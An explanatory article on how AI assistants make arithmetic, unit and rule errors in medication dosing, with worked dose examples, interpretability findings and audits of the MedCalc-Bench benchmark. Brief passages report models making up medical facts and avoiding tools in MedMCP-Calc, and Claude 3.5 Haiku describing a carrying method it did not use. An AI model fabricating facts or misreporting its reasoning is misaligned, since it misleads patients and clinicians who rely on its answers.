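# Arithmetic and unit errors in AI assistants that give medication and dosing advice

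## How doses are calculated and how language models produce numbers

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how much of a medicine to take or to give a child. Clinicians use the same assistants to calculate doses, convert units and estimate a patient's risk. Each assistant runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text piece by piece, and its answer to a dosing question is usually a single number with a unit. The answer can be wrong because the assistant miscalculated (an arithmetic error) or gave the right number with the wrong unit (a unit error). Using the wrong dosing rule or an outdated body weight can do just as much harm, and a patient cannot tell which of these mistakes occurred from the final figure alone.

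Nurses, pharmacists and parents miscalculated doses long before chatbots existed, and they still do, although most doses need only school-level multiplication and division. The hard part is identifying the right rule, patient details and units before calculating.

### One dose from start to finish

A parent wants to know how much liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a feverish child who weighs 22 lb. The liquid contains 160 mg of the drug in every 5 mL.

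The parent, or the assistant, first needs a dosing rule, the instruction that fixes the dose. A common one for paracetamol in children is 15 mg for each kilogram of body weight, or 15 mg/kg. A complete rule also sets a minimum interval between doses and a daily limit, which matter a good deal to a parent who already gave some at lunchtime. Next come the patient's details. Here only the weight counts, but it has three parts: the number 22, the unit (pounds) and the date of the weighing. Researchers use the term parameter extraction for this step, in which a person or a program finds the values that a calculation needs in a note or a question. The rest is conversion and arithmetic:

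- 22 lb ÷ 2.2 = 10 kg
- 10 kg × 15 mg/kg = 150 mg
- 160 mg ÷ 5 mL = 32 mg in each mL
- 150 mg ÷ 32 mg/mL = 4.6875 mL

A parent cannot measure 4.6875 mL at home. With an oral syringe marked every 0.1 mL, the parent can measure 4.7 mL. With one marked every 0.5 mL, the nearest options are 4.5 mL (144 mg) and 5 mL (160 mg), and either is close enough. The last step is to state the dose so that the parent draws up that amount.

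Someone who skips the first line and reads 22 lb as 22 kg multiplies 22 by 15, gets 330 mg, and tells the parent to give 10.3 mL, which is 2.2 times the right dose. The error is hard to see because the rule and the multiplication are both correct, 330 mg suits a child who does weigh 22 kg (typically at about age seven), and 10 mL is an ordinary amount of liquid medicine. The dose also passes a check against the weight if the check uses the misread weight, since 330 divided by 22 is 15 mg/kg. To catch the mistake, someone has to ask whether a one-year-old can weigh 22 kg.

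### Five places where an error can enter

An error can occur in the rule, the input, the unit, the arithmetic or the wording. The table shows an example of each for the same child, whose correct dose is 150 mg, or 4.7 mL.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | Resulting dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Wrong dosing rule, formula or limit | 10 mg/kg, a usual figure for ibuprofen | 100 mg (3.1 mL) |
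| Input | Wrong, missing or outdated patient detail | 17 lb, from a check-up months ago | 116 mg (3.6 mL) |
| Unit | Right number, wrong unit | 22 lb read as 22 kg | 330 mg (10.3 mL) |
| Arithmetic | Right pieces, wrong result | Decimal point one place off in the last division | 1,500 mg (46.9 mL) |
| Wording | Right result, wrong or unclear statement | "4.7 teaspoons" in place of 4.7 mL | 752 mg (23.5 mL) |

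One arithmetic error is the tenfold error, a dose ten times too high or too low, usually because of a misplaced decimal point or zero. People also make this error when they write or type doses.

A calculator removes the slips in the fourth row, but other errors remain. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model wrote a small program for each of 55 medical calculators, a second model extracted the patient's values from the note, and the program did the calculation. The system gave 146 wrong answers on 1,100 test cases. In 80 of them, the second model had misread at least one value. In the other 66, the values were right, and the error was in the program's rule, a unit convention, the rounding, a date boundary or the form of the answer.

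Two of their cases show such errors. The first was an input error. A 47-year-old man with chest pain had atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, listed in his note, but the extracting model did not infer that he had high cholesterol. His HEART score, a ten-point scale of cardiac risk, therefore came out at 4, where the reference answer (the answer the test counts as correct) was 5. The second case asked for the dexamethasone equivalent of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone. The program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found a match, and applied the conversion for cortisone, a different steroid. It returned 4.89 mg, where the reference answer was 6.029 mg. The model had written the faulty rule into the code, so the program would have repeated the error for every patient on hydrocortisone.

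### Creatinine clearance, and a unit error that shows

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient with weak kidneys may need a smaller dose or a longer interval. To judge this, clinicians estimate creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of a waste product, creatinine, each minute. The Cockcroft-Gault formula does it from four facts about the patient. It is a clinical calculator, meaning a published formula or scoring table that turns patient data into a number:

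clearance in mL/min = (140 − age in years) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. His clearance is (140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4), which is 2,544 ÷ 100.8, or 25.2 mL/min. A healthy young adult's clearance is about 100 mL/min.

The formula doesn't specify which weight to use. The question in this case required an adjusted weight if the man was heavier than the ideal for his height. His ideal weight at 163 cm is 59.6 kg, and he weighs less than that, so the calculation should use his actual weight. Using the ideal weight instead would give 31.3 mL/min. Dosing rules often change at 30 mL/min, so this rule error, though numerically small, would raise his result above that threshold and lead to a larger dose.

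Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 µmol/L. If 124 is entered into the formula as mg/dL, the clearance comes out at about 0.3 mL/min, which is absurd because it means no kidney function in a man who may be well enough to walk into the clinic. This error is easy to catch, unlike the child's, because the two creatinine units differ by a factor of 88, compared with 2.2 for pounds and kilograms. But someone has to see the clearance figure to catch it. A dosing rule with a single cut-off at 30 mL/min gives the same dose for 0.3 as for 25.2, so an assistant that reports only the dose would hide the mistake. In a healthy patient, the same mistake would wrongly reduce the dose.

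### Risk figures

Some clinical calculators produce risk scores, numbers that represent how likely or how severe a patient's illness is, and clinicians use these in deciding whether to give a drug at all. The arithmetic is short, but its terms are easy to mix up. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 people with a heart condition have a stroke within a year if they take nothing, and 10 do if they take a drug. The absolute risk is the chance of a stroke, which is 2% without the drug and 1% with it. The relative risk is the chance with the drug divided by the chance without it, 1% ÷ 2%, or 0.5. The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the drop in absolute risk, 1 ÷ 0.01, so 100 people have to take the drug for a year to prevent one stroke.

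All three figures describe the same drug. An assistant that tells a patient the drug "lowers your risk by 50%" has calculated correctly, but the wording misleads a patient who takes it to mean 50 strokes avoided among 100 people. If the assistant then uses 50% as the drop in absolute risk, it will wrongly calculate the number needed to treat as 2.

### How a language model produces digits

A language model receives numbers as text, whereas a pocket calculator stores them as quantities. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The process is the same for digits and words.

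Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, describes GPT-5 as grouping digits in threes from the left, with any remaining one or two digits forming a final group. So 150 is a single token, while the 2544 of the kidney example splits into 254 and 4. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to use a similar scheme, and Gemini 2.5 appears to take one digit at a time. The grouping affected GPT-5's errors. When it added very long numbers, it was more accurate if the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no short group at the end.

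The order in which a model writes digits is also awkward for addition. A person adding on paper works from right to left because each column can carry into the one on its left. A model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digits first, before it has written any of the columns that might carry into them.

A language model can recall some products, such as 10 × 15 = 150, with little calculation because they occur so often in text. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) looked for this kind of recall in the Qwen2.5 family of open models. In the smallest model, which answered 2 to the question 1 × 1, accuracy on a multiplication rose somewhat with how often its numbers occurred in a large collection of web text (a correlation of 0.27). In the largest, the correlation was 0.04. Both correlations are weak, but the trend suggests that larger models rely less on memory and more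 on some method of calculation.

A model can also reach a number by writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token, so later steps can build on a correct result such as "22 lb is 10 kg" or on a mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that mathematical errors planted in models' reasoning often led the models to check their work or try again, whereas planted unit errors frequently carried through to the answer without comment. GPT-4o mini accepted one planted value, converted it further and ended at 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. The unit results need some caution because many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer, so a figure counted as wrong may sometimes have been right in other units. Still, they fit the case of the 22 lb child, where each line after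 the misreading is correct and gives the model no reason to go back.

The model can also pass the calculation to other software, such as a calculator or a short program that it writes, which is called tool use. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better at long additions than the models without it, and that its remaining errors came from not running any code or from miscopying the result. Tools cut arithmetic errors sharply, but they don't correct wrong inputs. A calculator that receives 22 × 15 returns 330 whether or not 22 was the right number to enter.

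### What researchers found inside the models

When a model answers an arithmetic problem directly, without written steps or a tool, the calculation must happen in its internal layers. Several groups have tried to trace this calculation, mostly for addition and mostly in models much smaller than those behind today's assistants.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They replaced parts of a model's internal activity during one arithmetic problem with activity recorded during another, and noted which replacements changed the answer. In the smaller Llama 3 model, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of these neurons each respond to one simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and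 180, while others respond because the first number is even or because of some other feature of the numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model answers 158 because the combined increase is largest for that number. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Accuracy on a given sum fell much further when they removed neurons whose patterns matched it than when they removed the same number of neurons whose patterns did not. The sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but the combined effect of those neurons in favour of the right answer was weaker. A method like this can be right nearly always and still fail on a sum that looks no harder than similar ones.

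Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a helix. One direction tracks the number's size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 track its remainders when divided by those numbers. Addition then resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten hours, 36 sits at 6, and adding 59 moves the hand forward nine hours to 5, the last digit of 95. The three models got between 77% and 98% of two-digit additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two rotations, and the helix accounted less well for some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. This leaves a gap in explaining dose calculations, which mostly need multiplication and division.

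Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the result, near 92. A parallel path worked like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace did show a memorised table for the last digits, but it showed a rough estimate of the total in place of the carried 1 and the sum of the tens. So when an assistant gives a dose first and explains it afterwards, the explanation may be a plausible textbook derivation that differs from how the model got the number, though it can still help a reader check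 the dose. If the steps are written before the answer, the answer can depend on them.

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A circle of period 2, examined one neuron at a time, should look roughly like a neuron that responds to even numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their clock may be one of several methods in the same model. In both accounts, as in Anthropic's, the model combines an approximate size with more exact information about the digits. However, Lindsey's group got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the two studies of open models used only numbers small enough to form one token. None of this work covers the strongest models of late 2026.

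Multiplication has been studied less. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, and the best got 60.8% right. Wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average. A dosing error of that size is usually harmless, since a child who should have 150 mg comes to no harm from 148 mg. The errors that injure people are off by a factor of 2.2 or 10, and they are more likely to come from mistakes with units or decimal points than from a mistake in carrying a digit.

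### How far plain arithmetic has improved

Written reasoning has brought the largest documented gain in accuracy. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested GPT-5 at its minimum and maximum reasoning settings. The share of exact answers rose from 76.6% to 98.4% for addition and subtraction, from 14.2% to 97.8% for multiplication and from 6.6% to 91.4% for division. An average multiplication took 21 tokens at the minimum setting and 8,749 at the maximum. The researchers told the model not to use a calculator, but they could not rule out that the company's system used one anyway, and they treat the results as an upper bound. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less on multiplication, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

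The low scores are less worrying for dosing than they look, because the test used numbers of up to 15 significant digits and counted an answer as wrong if any of those digits was wrong. By a more lenient measure in the same study, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning got about the first four digits of a product right on average, and a dose rarely needs more than three.

Sato tested numbers much closer to those used in medicine. GPT-5.2, without tools and instructed to give only the answer, got every product right up to 126 × 126. Its first failure was 127 × 82, where it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414, an error of about 1%. The one multiplication in the child's dose, 10 × 15, is well within that range, as is 53 × 48 in the kidney formula. The test did not cover division, which the other steps of the child's dose and the last step of the kidney formula, 2,544 ÷ 100.8, require. Sato also warns that a different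 prompt can produce errors even in the range where GPT-5.2 made none.

Language models have become better at arithmetic without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on multiplication problems that they had to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right, and the later GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. The researchers could not set the start of either model's reply, so selection effects may have shifted both figures somewhat, but these effects could hardly explain so large a gap.

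By November 2026 some models had near-perfect scores on applied calculations too. *MedPhysBench* (2026) covers medical physics, which includes calculating radiation doses. Four of the twelve models it tested got at least 99.3% of the calculations right within tolerance. The test marked nine of their answers wrong, but only five were model errors. The other four came from differences over a report on radiation shielding. The weaker models failed mostly on the clinical tasks at the test's third level. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent model, almost always left out the isocentric inverse-square correction, a factor that adjusts the dose for distance from the radiation source. Exact multiplication doesn't fix this because it is a rule error.

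## Benchmarks of clinical formulas and risk scores

Researchers mostly use MedCalc-Bench, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, to measure how well language models use clinical calculators. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *MEDCALC-BENCH* with 1,047 cases. Each case pairs a patient note, averaging about 530 words, with a question such as what the patient's creatinine clearance is. The model has to know the formula, find the values in the note and do the arithmetic. Calculating a child's paracetamol dose takes the same steps, so the benchmark covers much of what a dosing question requires, although very few of its cases concern a dose.

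### How the benchmark works

The group chose 55 calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. Thirty-six are equations that return a number or a date, and the other 19 are scoring tables that add up points for things like age, symptoms and past illnesses. GPT-3.5 searched more than 180,000 public patient notes, many of them published case reports, for ones that suited each calculator. GPT-4 then extracted the values, medical professionals checked and corrected them, and short programs calculated the reference answers. The group found no usable notes for 21 calculators, so it generated notes from templates or had clinicians write them.

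An answer to an equation counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while a score or a date has to match exactly. The 87-year-old man in the kidney example comes from this benchmark. The reference answer for his clearance is 25.2 mL/min, so any answer from about 24.0 to 26.5 mL/min counts as correct.

GPT-4 (2023) did best of the eight models in the original test. It got 20.8% right when it gave only the answer, 37.9% when it wrote out its steps, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. Those rates are out of date, but the breakdown by category still shows what the benchmark contains.

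| Category | Calculators | Cases | Example | GPT-4 with steps | GPT-4 with steps and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 12 | 240 | QT interval on a heart tracing | 71.3% | 77.5% |
| Laboratory values | 19 | 327 | LDL cholesterol | 26.3% | 51.7% |
| Dates | 3 | 60 | Due date of a pregnancy | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| Dosage conversions | 2 | 40 | Morphine equivalents | 40.0% | 37.5% |
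| Risk scores | 12 | 240 | Caprini score for blood clots | 27.5% | 33.8% |
| Severity scores | 4 | 80 | Pneumonia Severity Index | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Diagnosis scores | 3 | 60 | PERC rule for a clot in the lung | 28.3% | 53.3% |
| All | 55 | 1,047 | | 37.9% | 50.9% |

The dosage category makes up less than 4% of the cases. One of its two calculators converts a patient's opioids into an equivalent daily amount of morphine, and the other converts a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another. Neither works out a first dose from a patient's weight or kidney function. The notes in this category average 31 words, so the model has very little to search through, yet GPT-4 got only 15 of the 40 cases right when given a worked example. With so few cases, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the drop from 40.0% to 37.5%, a difference of one case, is not evidence of a real decline.

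Khandekar and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by the first thing that went wrong. With a worked example, GPT-4 failed on 49% of the cases. It used a wrong rule in 20% of all cases, misread the note in 13% and miscalculated in 16%. One arithmetic error came in a cholesterol calculation, 215 − 10 − (385 ÷ 5), where GPT-4 had the right formula and values but gave 142 instead of 128. Without the worked example, arithmetic had accounted for only 8%. GPT-4 had not become worse at sums. More of its answers now got past the rule and reached the step where a sum could go wrong. (GPT-4 did the sorting too, and people who checked 200 of its verdicts agreed with 89%.)

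### What a 5% tolerance hides and excuses

A final answer within 5% of the correct value can come from faulty steps. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed 108 faulty or outdated cases and used a language model to grade replies to the remaining 940. It checked the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a reply passed only if all four were right. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 62.7% under the old grading and 43.6% under the new, so about three in ten of the answers that had counted as correct failed the stricter check.

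Part of that drop could reflect stricter scoring rather than worse reasoning, because the group also replaced the 5% tolerance with a rule that demands more exactness the more decimals a model writes. For a clearance of 25.238 mL/min, an answer of 25.2 passes because it is within 0.05, but 25.20 fails because two decimals require a match within 0.005, even though no clinician would treat the two answers differently. Rounding probably explains little of the drop, though. When Wang and colleagues counted error types for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they found only 11 rounding errors across the 940 answers, compared with 757 formula errors, 426 arithmetic errors and 204 unit conversion errors. An answer could contain more than one type of error.

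The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts on 78.3% of its verdicts about extracted values, while the experts agreed with each other on 84.8%. It did better on the other three checks, but a reply has to pass all four, so even occasionally failing correct replies would lower the score. The 43.6% is best read as evidence that final-answer grading overstates a model's performance, though the size of the overstatement is somewhat uncertain.

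The effect of a tolerance on dose scoring depends on the drug and the rule. A child who weighs 22 lb should get 150 mg of paracetamol, and a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 142.5 to 157.5 mg. If the parent gives an old weight of 21 lb, the dose comes out at 143 mg and passes. The error is harmless here, but using an old weight will matter more for a baby who has gained several pounds since the last weighing. The tolerance would also reject 160 mg, the amount in a 5 mL syringe, although that is a sensible dose for this child.

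A 5% tolerance is too wide near a cut-off where the dose changes. If a patient's true clearance is 30.3 mL/min and the cut-off is 30, the benchmark would accept any answer between 28.8 and 31.8, even though answers below 30 lead to a different dose from answers above it. A test for dosing would have to check which side of the cut-off the answer falls on.

MedCalc-Bench also gives a zero to both an answer that is 6% off and a tenfold error, so its headline accuracy figures don't separate small errors from dangerous ones. Two models that each score 85% could therefore differ greatly in how much harm their mistakes would do.

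### Wrong reference answers

All these scores assume that the reference answers are right, and many of them aren't. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford checked the original 1,047 cases. They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to check each reference answer and how the benchmark's makers had derived it. In at least four of five runs, it flagged 279 of the answers (26.6%) as wrong in a way that mattered clinically. The flagged answers came from 40 of the 55 calculators.

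The group then had the same model work out every answer again, giving it the note and the question but not the original answer. The model could search the web, run code, or reply that the answer was unknown. It ran five separate times on each case. The group accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This produced new answers for 887 cases. In 220 of them the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the runs agreed that the note did not allow the calculation. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test.

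The group calls this a minimum because it counts the original answers as correct in the 160 cases where the runs did not produce a consistent answer. But the figure may also be too high. Scores are small whole numbers, so a 4 in place of a 5 is a 20% difference and is classed as "likely wrong", even when the answers differ because of a judgement call about one symptom.

Three physicians checked the answers by recalculating 50 of the 286 disputed cases, one physician per case, usually without seeing either answer. The new answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases (74%), and the original answers matched in 10 (20%). This comparison was more lenient because it counted a difference of one point on most scores as a match. The 20% is a poor estimate of the original answers' accuracy across the benchmark, because the group had picked cases where the old and new answers were furthest apart. The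 comparison does show that when the two differ widely, the new answer is usually closer to a physician's. But the new answer did not match the physician's in 13 of the 50 cases, and a single physician can also be wrong.

Some of the original errors are hard to excuse. One question asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin, but the note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 mistook the haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, which made the reference answer −2.75. That level is impossible for albumin in a living person. A model that correctly replied that the albumin was missing would have been marked wrong. Another question asks for a sodium correction meant for very high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

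Other cases have more than one defensible answer. The physicians often could not tell whether a score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge. For the opioid calculator, the conversion rule has changed. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a factor of 12 to convert methadone doses above 60 mg a day to morphine equivalents, while the current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at high doses. For 80 mg of methadone a day, the two rules give 960 mg and 376 mg. As of 2025, Maryland and Utah still published figures that reflected the older rule, so an assistant could follow one official document and give a result that differs from another's by a factor of 2.5.

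Errors in the original answers make models look worse than they are. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models, with web search and code, on the 887 cases with new answers. Graded against the original answers, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4%. The original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points, which would put their true accuracy at very roughly 80–90%. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because the new answers came from a language model with the same kinds of tools, and the tested models may share its mistakes. It also leaves out the 160 cases that Gemini could not settle, which are likely among the hardest.

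Wrong benchmark answers do more damage when developers also train models on them. The group trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 practice cases, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases that physicians had worked out, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4% and the copy trained on the new ones scored 51.9%. The difference shrank to about one point on other medical tests, so training on the faulty answers mostly made the model reproduce this benchmark's errors.

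### Faulty calculators and open-book prompting

The programs that produced the reference answers also contained errors. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared the code of all 55 calculators with the original publications, guidelines and MDCalc pages, with considerable help from language models, and reported more than 20 errors. Several involved units. The code for HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it. The code for the Child-Pugh score, which grades liver disease, had two digits swapped in the molecular weight of bilirubin (548.66 for 584.66), which is needed to convert between laboratory units. The code for the Charlson index, which adds up a patient's chronic illnesses, misspelled "liver disease", so no patient received the points for it.

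The fault most relevant to dosing was in the opioid calculator. It used a conversion factor of 0.13 for fentanyl skin patches, whereas the CDC's 2022 guidance gives 2.4. For a patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour, the wrong factor gives a morphine equivalent of about 3 mg a day instead of 60 mg. The benchmark would score the correct answer as wrong. As with the hydrocortisone fault, an assistant that used this calculator would repeat the error for every patient with a patch.

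Krohn-Grimberghe then ran an experiment on the benchmark's corrected successor, MedCalc-Bench Verified, which has 1,100 cases. Because doctors don't memorise these formulas, the prompt included the formula or scoring table along with the question, a method called open-book prompting. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Detailed instructions on how to work through the note added only half a point. A related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the cases.

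The starting figure of 51.9% is less reliable than the result. Both models could run Python code, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V quietly did so on some questions, which would explain why it started so far ahead of its successor. The formulas in the prompt came from the benchmark's own files, so the model had the versions that the benchmark's makers intended. Several calculators have more than one valid version, and a model that uses a different one is marked wrong without having made a medical mistake. Some of the 30-point gain therefore comes from using the same versions as the benchmark. That would still be useful in a hospital, which also wants everyone to use the same version.

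The same paper puts the benchmark's ceiling at 95–97%, but no model scored that. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting and with search and tools, only the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had failed in its best run. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Added to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved, that makes 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Of the other 58, 19 seemed to be due to faults in the reference answers or the grading and 10 were ambiguous. Counting all 29 as correct gives 97.4%. Both figures are based on the assumption that GPT-5.2 would have solved every case that the weaker model solved. If it had missed just 2% of those 902, the lower figure would fall to about 93%. The decision about which failures to excuse also took into account GPT-5.2's own assessment of them.

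From these runs, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling the formula, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting the right values. The first figure follows directly from the experiment, with the caveats above. The other two are less well supported. The arithmetic figure is the gap between the mid-range models and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 is better at reading notes as well as at calculating, so the gap doesn't isolate arithmetic. The paper's example of an arithmetic failure is also weak evidence. GLM-4.7 computed 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192, and an error of 0.7% cannot by itself push an answer outside a 5% tolerance.

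Extraction probably deserves more attention. In Zhong and colleagues' system, where programs did all the arithmetic, misread values alone caused errors in 80 of 1,100 cases (about 7%), although a small model did the reading. These errors can also change doses. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the July value because it mistook the outpatient visit for an admission. His clearance is 30.3 mL/min with the later value but 60.6 with the earlier one. A doctor who relied on the higher figure might give a full dose to a man whose kidneys had just lost half their function. Open-book prompting doesn't prevent this error, because the formula is the same for both dates.

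### Why scores for the same model differ

A percentage score on MedCalc-Bench means little unless the version of the test is given. The benchmark's makers have issued several corrected releases since November 2025. Ye and colleagues estimate that one of them, version 1.2, replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes the later 1,100-case version as having 20 questions for each calculator. The two dosage calculators therefore still supply only 40 cases.

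Ye and colleagues tested two Anthropic models on the benchmark's original release and on version 1.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on the original and 65.3% on version 1.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% and 80.5%. Anthropic had reported scores of 47.9% and 54.4% in January 2026 without naming the version. Ye and colleagues conclude that Anthropic most likely used the original release, which contained faulty answers.

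| Model | Version of the test | Help given | Correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | Worked example | 50.9% | Khandekar and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Original, 940 cases | None | 62.7% (43.6% with every step right) | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | Code | 62.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | Code | 80.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| GLM-4.6V | Verified | Possibly code | 51.9% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
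| GLM-4.6V | Verified | Formula, possibly code | 81.5% | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified 1.0.7 | Code | 86.2% | Zhong and colleagues, citing another study |

Models have improved, but the table's rise from 51% to 86% in two years is not a reliable measure of how much. The two rows for Sonnet 4.5 differ by 18 points and the two for GLM-4.6V by 30, with no change in either model. The last row is the most recent score here for a widely used assistant's model, and that model is behind the strongest public models of December 2026.

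### Risk scores

Even with a worked example, GPT-4 got only 33.8% of risk scores and 27.5% of severity scores right, its two lowest results in that setting. The addition is trivial, but the model must first establish many facts, 11.5 on average for a risk score and up to 31, compared with two for a physical measurement. Zhong and colleagues' system extracted 97.5% of values correctly. At that rate, if misreadings were independent and each one changed the total, a calculator with two inputs would be right 95% of the time, one with 11 or 12 about 74%, and one with 31 less than half the time. In practice, one misreading can cancel another or leave the points unchanged, but the calculation shows why a model can read a note almost perfectly and still get many scores wrong.

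Identifying the facts also requires judgement. A blood pressure of 160/100 implies hypertension even if the note never uses the word, and a drug list can imply a diagnosis, as with the man on atorvastatin whose HEART score came out a point too low. In Zhong and colleagues' error analysis, misread inputs accounted for most of the failures on the HEART score, the Charlson index, the Wells score for a clot in the lung and FeverPAIN, a score for sore throats.

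The effect of a one-point error depends on whether it changes the patient's risk group. Doctors usually treat a HEART score of 0 to 3 as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. Scoring the man 4 instead of 5 kept him in the moderate group, so the benchmark counted an error that would probably not have changed his care. Scoring a patient 3 instead of 4 could send home someone who should have stayed for more tests. Exact matching counts both errors equally, just as the 5% tolerance doesn't account for a dosing cut-off.

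A model's answer to the same question can also vary between runs. In their relabelling, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same note and instructions five times, and in 160 of 1,047 cases (15%) the answers varied too much for them to accept any. A user who asks once has no sign that the next answer would differ. Overall accuracy does not reveal this variation. Two complete runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original test scored 62.7% and 62.5%, but runs with similar scores can get different questions right.

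MedCalc-Bench also names the calculator in each question, whereas clinicians have to choose it themselves. When researchers tested that choice separately, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, chose the right calculator 66.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for human annotators. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) is closer to real clinical work. Its 118 tasks describe the problem vaguely and require the model to look up the patient's data in a database of health records. Of the 23 models tested, even Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, got only 33.9% of the calculations right. Some models avoided using the tools they had, and some made up medical facts. The tasks differ from MedCalc-Bench in too many ways to attribute the low score to any one difference, but models that do well when given the patient's note and the name of the formula can evidently do much worse without them.

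A risk score still has to be converted into a probability, since a HEART score of 5 does not mean a 5% or 50% chance of a heart attack. A patient who asks about the benefit of a drug needs the absolute risk with and without it. MedCalc-Bench covers little of this. Its Framingham calculator does estimate a person's ten-year chance of heart disease, with a relative tolerance of 5%, so a reference answer of 10% allows anything from 9.5% to 10.5%. But a model gets full marks for the number alone, even if it would confuse relative with absolute risk when explaining it to a patient. The benchmark has no calculator for the number needed to treat.

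### From patient notes to dosing advice

The benchmark is most useful for dosing where a formula feeds directly into a dose, as with creatinine clearance, body surface area and ideal weight. A model that miscalculates these will give wrong doses however well it knows the drug. Khandekar and colleagues rightly called a good score necessary but not sufficient for using a model in medical calculation. Even "necessary" needs some caution, because the audits showed that a model can lose points on the original release for correct answers.

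The benchmark omits much of what determines a safe dose. The answer to a parent's question about paracetamol depends on the strength of the medicine, the time of the last dose and the daily limit, and no calculator in the benchmark combines these. The notes also differ from what people type into an assistant. A parent might write two lines and leave out the child's weight, whereas many of the notes are case reports, which doctors write for other doctors after the diagnosis is known. One task is to apply the PERC rule, which helps doctors decide whether to look for a clot in the lung, to a patient whose scan had already shown clots in both lungs.

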